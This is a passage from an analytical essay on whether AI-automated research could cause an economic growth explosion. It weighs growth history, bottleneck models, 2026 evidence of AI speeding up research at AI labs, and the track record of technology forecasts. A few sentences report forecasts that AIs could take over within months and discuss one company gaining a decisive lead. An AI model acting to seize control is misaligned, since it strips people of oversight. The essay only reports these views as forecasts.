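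Christiano, who prefers the single curve, thinks only farming gives a clear reason to expect a break. Total food is what people find plus what they grow, so the amount they grow can rise steadily for a long time without affecting the total much. Once they grow more than they find, the total starts to grow at farming's faster rate. The same could happen with AI. If the automated part of the economy doubled every year or two, it would barely affect total growth at first, but once it made up a tenth of the economy, it would be adding about five percentage points to annual growth.

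Industry fits this pattern less well. Rinehart (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think*, puts Britain's growth in its strongest years at 2.3% a year, about the same as in the United States since 2000. If industry had been a new sector growing at its own rate of 5% or 12%, Britain, as the first country to industrialise, should have approached that rate as the sector came to dominate its economy, but it never did.

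One possible explanation in Hanson's paper is that the new mode was really science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. But many things were growing at different speeds in 1750, so it is fairly easy to find one in hindsight that matches the economy's later growth. Hanson says the match is only weak evidence.

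### Clancy's test

People who think AI could make growth ten times faster often cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. The best-known example is Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, which concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. Clancy (2026) argues in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* that the comparison is misleading.

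Clancy starts with output per person in the United Kingdom, which grew by about 0.07% a year from 1252 to 1652 and by about 1.02% a year from 1850 to 1913, roughly 15 times as fast. Ten times 0.07% is 0.7%, which a good harvest could produce. If growth typically differed from its average by five percentage points, about 45% of years would have exceeded 0.7%. Ten times today's average is around 20%, and hardly any year comes close. He concludes that growth at ten times the average was fairly common when the Industrial Revolution began and is much rarer now.

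He then compares the acceleration with the standard deviation of year-to-year growth. Growth rose by 0.95 percentage points, from 0.07% to 1.02%. If the standard deviation was five points then and is four now (both figures are illustrative), the rise was about a fifth of a standard deviation, which would be about 0.8 points today. Adding that to 2% gives 2.8%, which is also Clancy's estimate of what a similar acceleration would mean for the richest economies now.

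Clancy is right about the ratio, because small errors in a starting rate close to zero change it enormously. If medieval growth was 0.03% rather than 0.07%, the Industrial Revolution was a 34-fold acceleration, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. An infinite ratio would not mean that growth could now become infinitely faster. The same problem affects Hanson's factors of 60 and 250.

His comparison of single years is less convincing because it doesn't measure how long growth persisted, and that persistence was unprecedented. People in 1700 had lived through plenty of years with 1% growth, but not sixty in a row. Incomes take about a thousand years to double at 0.07% a year, and under seventy at 1.02%.

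The year-to-year variation is also a strange yardstick because it came largely from harvests, wars and disease, which have no obvious connection with how far new technology can raise the trend. If medieval England had halved the swings in its output by building better granaries, the same Industrial Revolution would count as twice as large, and the forecast for today would rise from 2.8% to 3.6%, even though modern technology would be no different. The result also depends on stopping in 1913, since growth later rose to about 2% a year.

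A growth transition is hard for people living through it to notice because growth varies so much from year to year. If annual growth has a standard deviation of five percentage points, it takes about 110 years of data to be reasonably sure that the average has risen by 0.95 points. Someone could therefore have lived their whole life during the Industrial Revolution without being able to detect it in the output figures.

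The way growth improved may be a better argument for Clancy's conclusion. Much of the gain since the eighteenth century came from economies shrinking less often and less deeply, rather than growing faster in good years. Rich economies rarely shrink now, so they have little left to gain that way. To reach 20% a year, they would have to grow far faster in good years than they ever have, and the Industrial Revolution is a weak precedent for that.

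Some economists who reject explosive growth still find growth above 2.8% plausible. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, but suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. That would roughly double incomes in 15 years. They say this isn't a forecast, but they reason about how AI would affect the economy, which Clancy's method leaves out.

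### What the record can say about the next transition

The long record shows that growth can settle at a much higher rate, but it is much less informative about the cause. Economists still disagree about what caused the transition to industry, the best-documented case. According to Clark's *The Industrial Revolution*, efficiency growth in England rose from almost zero to almost 1% a year, apparently within about 50 years of 1800, and nobody has a simple explanation that works. *Explosive growth from substitution* proposes that new technology let producers rely less on land, which had always limited output. If that is right, a technology that let them rely less on labour might have a similar effect. This argument depends on what caused the transition, not on growth figures from the Stone Age.

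Hanson's data include no technologies, so he also needed a separate argument that machines would start the next growth mode. He focused on labour because it is always scarce, and ruled out even radical nanotechnology because manufacturing was less than 10% of American output. He expected growth to speed up because factories can make machine workers faster than people can raise children, because computing gets cheaper faster than the economy grows, and because a larger computer industry would improve its products even sooner. If he is wrong about any of this, AI could fail to start a new growth mode even if the ones he identified are real.

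The estimated chance of another transition in a given century depends heavily on how we count. Two transitions in two million years is one per 10,000 centuries, which makes the chance about 0.01%. But output has doubled about 26 times in that period, or 13 times per transition, so at four doublings a century the chance is about 27%. Hanson counts doublings because people in a larger economy make more attempts to find a faster way to grow. This is plausible, but two transitions are too few to test it.

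The lack of clear signs so far is only weak evidence against another transition. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve indicators, and in July 2026 it found no decisive evidence of a transformation. But Hanson would not have expected any until very late. In his article, if the next transition is about as gradual as the industrial one, the economy starts doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable change.

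A sceptic who expects growth to stay near 2% because it has always been there is therefore relying on a short period that began just after the last big change. But the historical record is also evidence against the idea that only the origin of life is a fair comparison for AI. By Hanson's figures, farming and industry each made the economy grow at least sixty times faster, even though human brains had changed little.

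## Whether automating research sets a technology apart

Growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century, when higher output no longer led to more people who could have ideas. Libraries, microscopes and computers have made researchers more productive, but anyone who wanted much more research still had to find more researchers. A machine that could do a researcher's whole job would remove that limit, because anyone with enough money could buy more machines. This is the strongest reason to treat AI as an exception. The argument requires only that machines can do the tasks researchers do, whether or not intelligence has an essence or is a single quantity.

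*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates how fast this could happen. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. AI research effort could grow about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. At those rates, if AI research effort were 1% of human effort this year, it would be about a quarter of human effort next year and nearly six times human effort the year after. However, doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double the number of discoveries.

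### When output can buy research

In the idea production function, the rate of new ideas depends on the number of people looking for them (*L*), how much they get in each other's way (λ) and whether earlier ideas make new ones easier or harder to find (φ). If machines can do the searching, people can raise *L* by buying more machines. More ideas raise output, and the extra output pays for more research, as in Kremer's loop but with machines in place of children.

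Whether growth then accelerates depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose output rises in proportion to technology, a fixed share of output pays for research, and the first doubling of technology takes 20 years.

| Who does the research | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of people | 1.5 times | 20 years | 30 years | 45 years | 68 years |
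| Machines bought with output | 1.5 times | 20 years | 15 years | 11 years | 8 years |
| Machines bought with output | 2.5 times | 20 years | 25 years | 31 years | 39 years |

In the second row, each doubling of technology doubles the research effort, but the next doubling needs only 1.5 times as much research. Each doubling therefore takes three quarters as long as the one before, and if nothing outside the model intervened, infinitely many would fit into 80 years. In the third row, effort still doubles each time, but the research needed for the next doubling more than doubles, so growth slows down even though machines do all the research.

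Growth accelerates if λ and φ add up to more than one. With λ at 1, φ is about 0.4 in the first machine case and −0.3 in the second, so growth accelerates only in the first. The first two rows have the same φ, which people could have measured long before any machine did research. Past growth under a φ of 0.4 would look unremarkable because the loop was missing.

### Thorstad's critique of the growth assumptions

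In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that machines may reach the human level, but challenges the claim's assumptions about growth. He explicitly sets aside weaker claims about the economy.

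Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. Adjusted for inflation, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but only because research effort rose about eighteenfold. He thinks AIs doing research would also find progress increasingly hard, because the difficulty comes from the problem and not from whoever is working on it.

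He is probably right about that, but the chip figures support him less than they seem to. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, there were about 21 doublings in that period. An eighteenfold rise in research over 21 doublings means that each doubling needed about 15% more research than the one before. So if chips had done the research themselves, progress would have kept its pace if each doubling in capacity added only 15% to useful research effort, and would have accelerated if each added more.

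The calculation is limited because chip research also needs factories and test equipment, which faster chips don't supply. The 15% may also rise, since Thorstad points out that transistors were already only about ten times as wide as a typical atom. But the calculation shows that even if ideas get harder to find, each discovery may add enough to the research effort to make up for it. Drug research has no such feedback loop, because new drugs add almost nothing to the number of people looking for drugs.

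Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. For example, computers' chess ratings have risen linearly while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. The example is weaker than it looks, because every 400 rating points multiply a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in ratings means exponential growth in those odds. He is more convincing when he asks people who expect an intelligence explosion to name a measure of intelligence and show that it grows as they claim.

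Thorstad's criticism of two earlier arguments is convincing. The philosopher David Chalmers's main support for the idea that smarter designers build proportionately smarter machines was a comparison of Alan Turing with an average person. As Thorstad says, that is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Nick Bostrom inferred from Moore's law that improvement gets easier as machines get better, but he assumed research effort had stayed about constant. Correcting this error lowers φ from 1 to about 0.8 if λ is 1, but on chip data alone, λ and φ still add up to well over one.

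### What happens when half the tasks become free

A more serious problem is that research and production consist of many tasks, and machines may not be able to do all of them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) suggest that growth may depend less on what we do well than on what is essential and hard to improve. A restaurant with a machine that chops vegetables instantly still can't serve more meals than its ovens can cook.

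Economists describe this with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero it can't at all, as with left and right shoes. If all tasks matter equally and *Yᵢ* is the output of task *i*, total output is

(average of Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to one divided by the average of 1/*Yᵢ*. Suppose every task starts with an output of 1. If half the tasks become free and unlimited, their 1/*Yᵢ* falls to zero, the average falls from 1 to a half, and total output doubles. If the people who used to do those tasks also move to the remaining ones, each remaining task gets twice as much labour and total output rises to four times its original level.

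| Elasticity σ | Output if people stay in their old tasks | Output if people move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 32 |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

Even if half of all tasks could be done for free, output may no more than double, which is why many economists doubt that AI will make growth explode. But the limit isn't always low. A fourfold increase spread over twenty years would mean growth of about 7% a year, more than three times the American average, before it faded. The limit also rises steeply as the last tasks become free. With σ at 0.5 and people able to move to the remaining tasks, output would rise a hundredfold if 90% of tasks became free and ten-thousandfold if 99% did.

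In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call the remaining tasks "weak links" and estimate how these tasks have affected growth so far. They conclude that automation raised productivity mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. They estimate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared. The 87% is rough because they used ChatGPT's Deep Research to find out which tasks businesses automated each year, a step they call "heroic".

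They then let automation speed up the search for ideas and ideas speed up automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business in general, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes and income becomes infinite in about 2060. In both cases growth accelerates for at least fifty years, or until the explosion, which comes only when machines take over the last weak links.

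The same model produces both scenarios with different settings, so its forecast depends mainly on how fast automation goes. We can't determine that speed from the history of automation if AI can learn new tasks much faster than earlier machines could. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks disagreement over weak links largely explains why economists expect so much less from AI than AI researchers do.

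Charles Jones, who worked on both of these models, doesn't rule out an explosion. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that people still have to decide which hypothesis a computer should test, and that machines must take over the vast majority of weak links before growth speeds up much. But he also calls faster growth "distinctly possible", despite 150 years of growth at 2%. Erdil and Besiroglu reached a similar view after reviewing nine objections to explosive growth, including bottlenecks and regulation. They found most of the objections unlikely to be decisive, but didn't think anyone could be highly confident that explosive growth would happen.

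Full automation could also raise growth without making ideas easier to find. Growiec and Prettner point out that while people remain essential, adding more machines eventually stops helping, because there aren't enough people to work with them. Once machines can do every essential task, output can grow about as fast as people can build computers and robots. They estimate this at 20% to 30% a year, assuming that energy supplies keep up. Growth that fast would be a growth-rate transition even if φ turned out to be low.

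### Research by AI in 2026

Until 2026, people had to argue about this without seeing AI do much research. The change was most visible in mathematics. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Another proof released that day settled the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

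These results are strong evidence that machines can have important new ideas, not just help people have them. But mathematics has unusually few weak links, because a mathematician needs no laboratory and a computer can check many proofs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* itself predicted that progress would speed up most in fields like mathematics and computer science, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development.

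Scientists in other fields describe the kind of bottleneck that economists expected. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The bottleneck seems to be moving from having ideas to testing them. Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week would allow at most about 21% more work of the same kind, which is useful but far from a transformation. We can't tell from the survey how the balance will change if AI also learns to plan and run experiments.

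#### The pace of work at Anthropic

The loop should appear first in AI research, because the field's main products are better AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

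Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses an idea production function to work out how much AI must have helped the researchers:

1. Models improve partly because companies use more computing power to train them, which didn't speed up. If overall progress doubled, the rate of improvement in methods must have risen more than that, perhaps two- to threefold.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a threefold speed-up from work alone requires nine times as much work, because the square root of nine is three. A twofold speed-up requires four times as much.
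3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so by now AI may need to be multiplying researchers' work about tenfold just to keep up the new pace.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about twelvefold. Self-reports are poor evidence, and METR (2026) urges caution about two earlier ones of about twofold and fourfold. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. It might not compound, because part of each gain only offsets the problems getting harder, as her third step shows. The last two rows of the table above show both possibilities.

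The doubling is also uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Others accept that Anthropic sped up but give different reasons. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. Counting this extra computing power reduces AI's share of the speed-up to less than half. In the model he uses, progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. Ten times the labour would then make progress about 3.5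 times faster, while ten times the labour and computing would make it ten times faster.

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that Anthropic adopted a known method late. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training them to reason through problems at length. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused this later speedup, we might expect progress among the leading models overall to have sped up a second time, but each company seems to have had only one doubling. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found that reasoning models drove the acceleration it saw in three of four measures, though it was published in April, about halfway through the year of faster progress that METR studied.

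#### Whether the bottleneck has appeared

Anthropic has also reported that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Kwa, a researcher at METR, used this to test the bottleneck argument. If coding had been half of the work, and no amount of code could make up for a shortage of anything else, even instant coding would only have doubled the amount of code worth writing (the top row of the σ table). An eightfold increase therefore seems to rule out a σ of zero, unless much of the extra code is of little use. This is a major caveat, because when coding takes less effort, people will write some code they wouldn't have bothered with before.

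Tom Davidson, who wrote the Open Philanthropy report on explosive growth, draws a similar conclusion from METR's study. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he argues that if extra labour has already doubled the pace of progress, a shortage of computing power for experiments can't be as tight a limit as some economists thought. He still finds it plausible that the limit will appear later. But his argument assumes that the speed-up came from labour. If Tadepalli is right that research computing grew as well, the doubling is much weaker evidence of what labour could do by itself.

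Data may be another bottleneck. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. An AI that is very good at inventing designs might therefore speed up progress less than we'd expect, unless it can also improve the data.

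#### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a longer record of its own progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. OpenAI measures it before training the model further to reason and follow instructions. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

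The date fits the idea that AI had begun to help, but the curve doesn't show what caused the change. The earlier period was also unusually slow. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw proposes that OpenAI had failed for two years to train larger models successfully, then solved the problem and benefited from two years of ordinary human research all at once. If so, loss would fall quickly for a while even if nobody was finding ideas any faster.

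Loss also fails to capture much of what makes models useful. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability, a difference due largely to later training. Kaplan (2026) makes the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's loss curve. The sevenfold figure is therefore good evidence that one part of AI development sped up at one company, but weak evidence that AI caused the speedup. The evidence for AI as the cause would be stronger if loss kept falling at the new rate for several years, because a backlog of delayed improvements would run out.

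### Whether this is still an intuition

Premise 3 of the sceptical argument is that the case for an exception rests on a concept intuition. That is wrong for a growth-rate transition driven by automated research. The case for that transition rests on a specific sequence of events, and it works without the word "intelligence". It is also testable, since it would have been much weaker if AI had become very good at coding and mathematics without AI research getting faster. The evidence from 2026 is disputed, but most of it suggests that AI research did get faster.

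We still can't tell from the argument whether growth will rise to 3% or 30%. That depends largely on how much the last human tasks would hold back output once nearly everything else was free, and on how fast discoveries get harder once AI is well beyond today's. Nobody has observed either. Economists estimated σ in economies where people did most of the work, and the 15% figure for chips comes from one industry in which people did the research. Anyone who is sure that the loop will run away, or that some essential task will always need a person, is relying on intuition about these two unknowns.

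The evidence gives much less support to a local takeoff. OpenAI and Anthropic sped up at different times, and each overtook the other. If AI's help with research depends on models that several companies have, it may speed them all up without giving any one a decisive lead. A company could gain such a lead by keeping its best model for its own research, but only if the model improved faster than rivals could catch up.

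## How earlier forecasts turned out

People have felt sure before that a technology would change everything. A strong intuition about AI deserves more weight than sceptics give it if those people were usually right, but very little if people said the same about every important invention.

### Claims of a break with history

In August 1858 ships finished laying the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic. That year Charles Briggs and Augustus Maverick wrote in *The Story of the Telegraph* that old hostilities could not survive an instrument that let all nations exchange their thoughts. The cable failed within weeks, and the American Civil War began less than three years later. In 1870 Otto von Bismarck helped start a war between Prussia and France by publishing a telegram he had shortened to make it sound insulting. Later cables did change trade, for example by bringing cotton prices in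 Liverpool and New York closer together.

The historian Henry Adams had a similar reaction to electricity. In his autobiography he describes standing among the dynamos at the Paris exhibition of 1900, "his historical neck broken by the sudden irruption of forces totally new". Fisher and Severini discuss his failed prediction that thought would accelerate to infinity by 2025. But in a 1905 letter he expected explosives to reach "cosmic violence" within a century or half a century, and they did so in only forty years.

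Forecasts about radium had a more definite basis. In 1903 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy calculated that radioactive change releases at least 20,000 times as much energy as any chemical change, and perhaps a million times as much. In *The Interpretation of Radium* (1909), Soddy imagined people using this energy to thaw the poles and make deserts bloom. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, expected the next generation to have electricity "too cheap to meter". Electricity is still metered, and nuclear power stations supply about a tenth of the world's total.

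Forecasts about nuclear weapons did much better. H. G. Wells had read Frederick Soddy's work on radioactivity, and in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free* aircraft destroy cities with "atomic bombs" and the survivors form a world government. Atomic bombs were built and used in 1945, but no world government followed. In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), the strategist Bernard Brodie argued that armed forces, whose main purpose had been to win wars, would now have to concentrate on preventing them. His argument has held up fairly well, since the major nuclear powers have not fought a full-scale war with one another. The bomb was a break with history in warfare, but it had little effect on economic growth.

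Soddy's figure helps explain the difference. It showed that a small amount of matter held enough energy to destroy a city, but not what a power station would cost to build.

Eric Drexler also reasoned from physics in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He proposed tiny machines that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves, and thought they would matter as much as the Industrial Revolution, antibiotics and nuclear weapons combined. Forty years later, nobody has built one. Living cells show that molecular machines are possible, but they don't show how to make a general-purpose one.

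The writer John Perry Barlow called the internet the most transforming technological event since the capture of fire in the August 1995 issue of *Harper's*. The internet did change how people shop, work and argue, and American productivity grew unusually fast for about a decade before slowing again. Barlow didn't say what he would measure, so nobody can show that he was wrong, but the growth figures don't show a change on the scale he described.

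Vernor Vinge's 1993 forecast about AI is still open. Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, wrote that he would be surprised if machines smarter than people arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Fisher and Severini treat his paper as the template for most later arguments that AI will transform society. For much of the time since 1993, his forecast looked likely to fail as Henry Adams's had, but it no longer looks that way.

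### Changes that people did not expect

On 9 October 1903, a *New York Times* editorial suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might need between one million and ten million years to build a working flying machine. The Wright brothers flew ten weeks later. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years.

In September 1933 Rutherford, who knew more about atomic nuclei than almost anyone, dismissed the idea of getting power from them as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In a February 1995 *Newsweek* article, the astronomer Clifford Stoll ridiculed the idea that people would buy books and newspapers over the internet.

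The most relevant case is the Industrial Revolution, because it changed the growth rate of the whole economy. The historian E. A. Wrigley has pointed out that Adam Smith, Malthus and David Ricardo all thought growth would eventually stall, largely because the supply of land was fixed. They were the leading economists of their time and were reasoning about causes, but they made this forecast as the largest acceleration of growth in the written record was beginning.

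### Why such lists mislead

Anyone can make either side look foolish by choosing selectively from these examples. People repeat predictions that turned out very wrong or very right, and forget the many unremarkable ones. They also remember what famous people said about technologies that became important. Somebody probably predicted that a now-forgotten machine would start a new age, but we'd have to search old newspapers to find out.

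Some of the best-known failed forecasts were never made. There is no good evidence that Charles Duell, the US commissioner of patents, said in 1899 that everything that could be invented had been invented, though many articles report that he did.

The list shows that people have been very confident about technologies that left growth unchanged, and that experts have missed changes just before they happened. But we can't tell from it how often either happens. For that we need forecasts that somebody collected before checking which came true.

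### Studies of long-range forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had experts grade the list in 2002, and they judged fewer than half the forecasts both good and on time. The figure was about 80% for computers and communications. Albright thought this was partly because those fields had followed steady trends that forecasters could extend, such as the falling cost of computing.

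Karnofsky, whose estimates for AI appeared earlier, commissioned a study of predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein to find out whether long-range forecasting works. Roughly half of the predictions clear enough to grade had come true, and in 2022 he concluded that the track record of futurists seemed fine. He thought Asimov's record looked good but Heinlein's did not.

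The programmer Dan Luu disagreed later that year. He checked the predictions of other well-known futurists, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and found that most had got less than a tenth right. He also thought the grading in the study Karnofsky relied on was too generous. He believed the futurists with bad records tended to apply one grand idea to everything or extend exponential curves without looking closely, while people who knew a field in detail did better.

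Much of this disagreement comes from whose forecasts they graded and how strictly. Kurzweil graded his own forecasts for 2009 and called 86% of them correct, while volunteers accepted about 42%. A percentage also means little unless we know how hard the predictions were, since anyone can score well by predicting the obvious. Muehlhauser reviewed the whole literature for Open Philanthropy in 2019 and concluded that most old forecasts were too vague, and too rarely came with probabilities, to show much about how well people can forecast decades ahead.

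Luu's complaint about grand ideas counts against forecasts that rest on an intuition about a concept. But almost none of the forecasts in these studies were about a change in world growth, so they are a weak test of that claim.

### How forecasts of AI have done

Forecasts about AI are easier to check because many recent ones came with numbers and dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

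| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
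| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more in the first two rows.

The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers answered a survey, and their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those in September 2026, a few weeks before it released results on hundreds of other open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%. Survey answers depend heavily on wording, and a comment on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* mentions a case in which changing the question changed the answer by a factor of 750,000. But wording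 is unlikely to explain a 28-year error that so many other forecasters shared.

Detailed reasoning about AI has predicted events surprisingly well. In August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year story called "What 2026 Looks Like", and Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) judged it frighteningly accurate. In 2025, Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, a much more dramatic scenario, and by Todd's account events have since moved 70% to 90% as fast as in that scenario. Kokotajlo is now well known partly because he was right, so some of the same selection bias applies to him as to Wells.

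Todd thinks he went wrong mainly because AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he placed his forecasts halfway between the older trend and the new one. Extending the new trend would have worked better. Since that is itself a simple way to forecast from the past, his errors are not enough to conclude that the inside view beat the outside view. He also misread the trend's shape. At an early stage, going from 2% to 4% on a test is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so low scores made progress look slower than it was.

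Most cautious forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now. People who relied on the history of earlier technologies were therefore right that the technology would affect the economy slowly, but they misjudged how fast the technology itself would advance.

Expert opinion has changed a lot since the forecasts in Todd's comparison. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes forecasters moving their dates earlier after METR's report on research at Anthropic, but also lists many who remain sceptical. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) reports that Christiano, for years the leading gradualist, now thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months, though he stresses that the timing is very uncertain. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports experts saying that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon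 as next year.

However, opinion on AI has swung before. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that in October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take a decade to make them work. Two months later he compared them to a powerful alien tool. One new model accounted for most of the change, and it was roughly in line with a publicly available trend.

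The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested a way to guard against such swings. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes him asking whether he would have agreed twenty years ago that this year's news looked like the beginning of a singularity. Aaronson says he would have, and that he isn't allowed to change the standard now. It's a good rule, but in 2006 he would have recognised a leap in what machines can do, which is different from a leap in economic growth.

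### Scoring Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky made many smaller predictions while arguing about a local takeoff. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, scored those in the book of their debate by which man's view would have left a believer more surprised by what happened. Hanson came out slightly ahead. The last column of the table updates the result to December 2026.

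| Question | Better forecast in the essay | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky (no) | Unchanged |
| Will AI come before brain emulations? | Yudkowsky (yes) | More clearly Yudkowsky |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | Hanson (yes) | Still disputed |
| Do improvements to one AI help others? | Hanson (yes) | Unchanged |
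| Does computing power matter more than clever design? | Hanson (yes) | Hanson, by less |
| Do AIs need the knowledge people have built up? | Hanson (yes), slightly | About even |
| Does progress come from many small insights? | Hanson (yes) | Hanson, by less |
| Is human-level AI at least a century away? | Not scored | Strongly against Hanson |

Yudkowsky's worst prediction was about computing power. He estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's. A small team with the right design might therefore build such a mind, and in 2006 his institute was raising money to try. But the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, a roughly 65,000-fold increase. By Wiblin's estimate, the industry is investing about $600 billion in 2026. Several large companies lead the industry,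 sell their models to the public, and quickly copy each other's ideas, which is much closer to what Hanson described.

Some readers disagreed with the essay's verdict on sharing. One pointed out that people can't transfer knowledge directly between two language models, and that the best alternative is to train one on the other's output. Another said that companies mostly throw old models away and train new ones, which would have surprised Hanson. Both objections seem fair, but when one company finds a better way to train models, its rivals soon adopt it, and that matters more for whether a single project can pull ahead.

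The answers on human knowledge and small insights have shifted towards Yudkowsky largely because of newer training methods. In 2017 he cited AlphaGo Zero as a sign that an AI could do without human knowledge. The essay replied that GPT-4 had learned from a large part of everything people have written. Newer models also start from human writing, but then improve by attempting huge numbers of problems whose answers a computer can check. Wiblin reports that progress on one broad index became two to three times faster when models trained this way arrived in September 2024. The speedup looks more like the result of one large insight than of many small ones, although the method spread between companies as Hanson would have expected.

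#### Hanson's century

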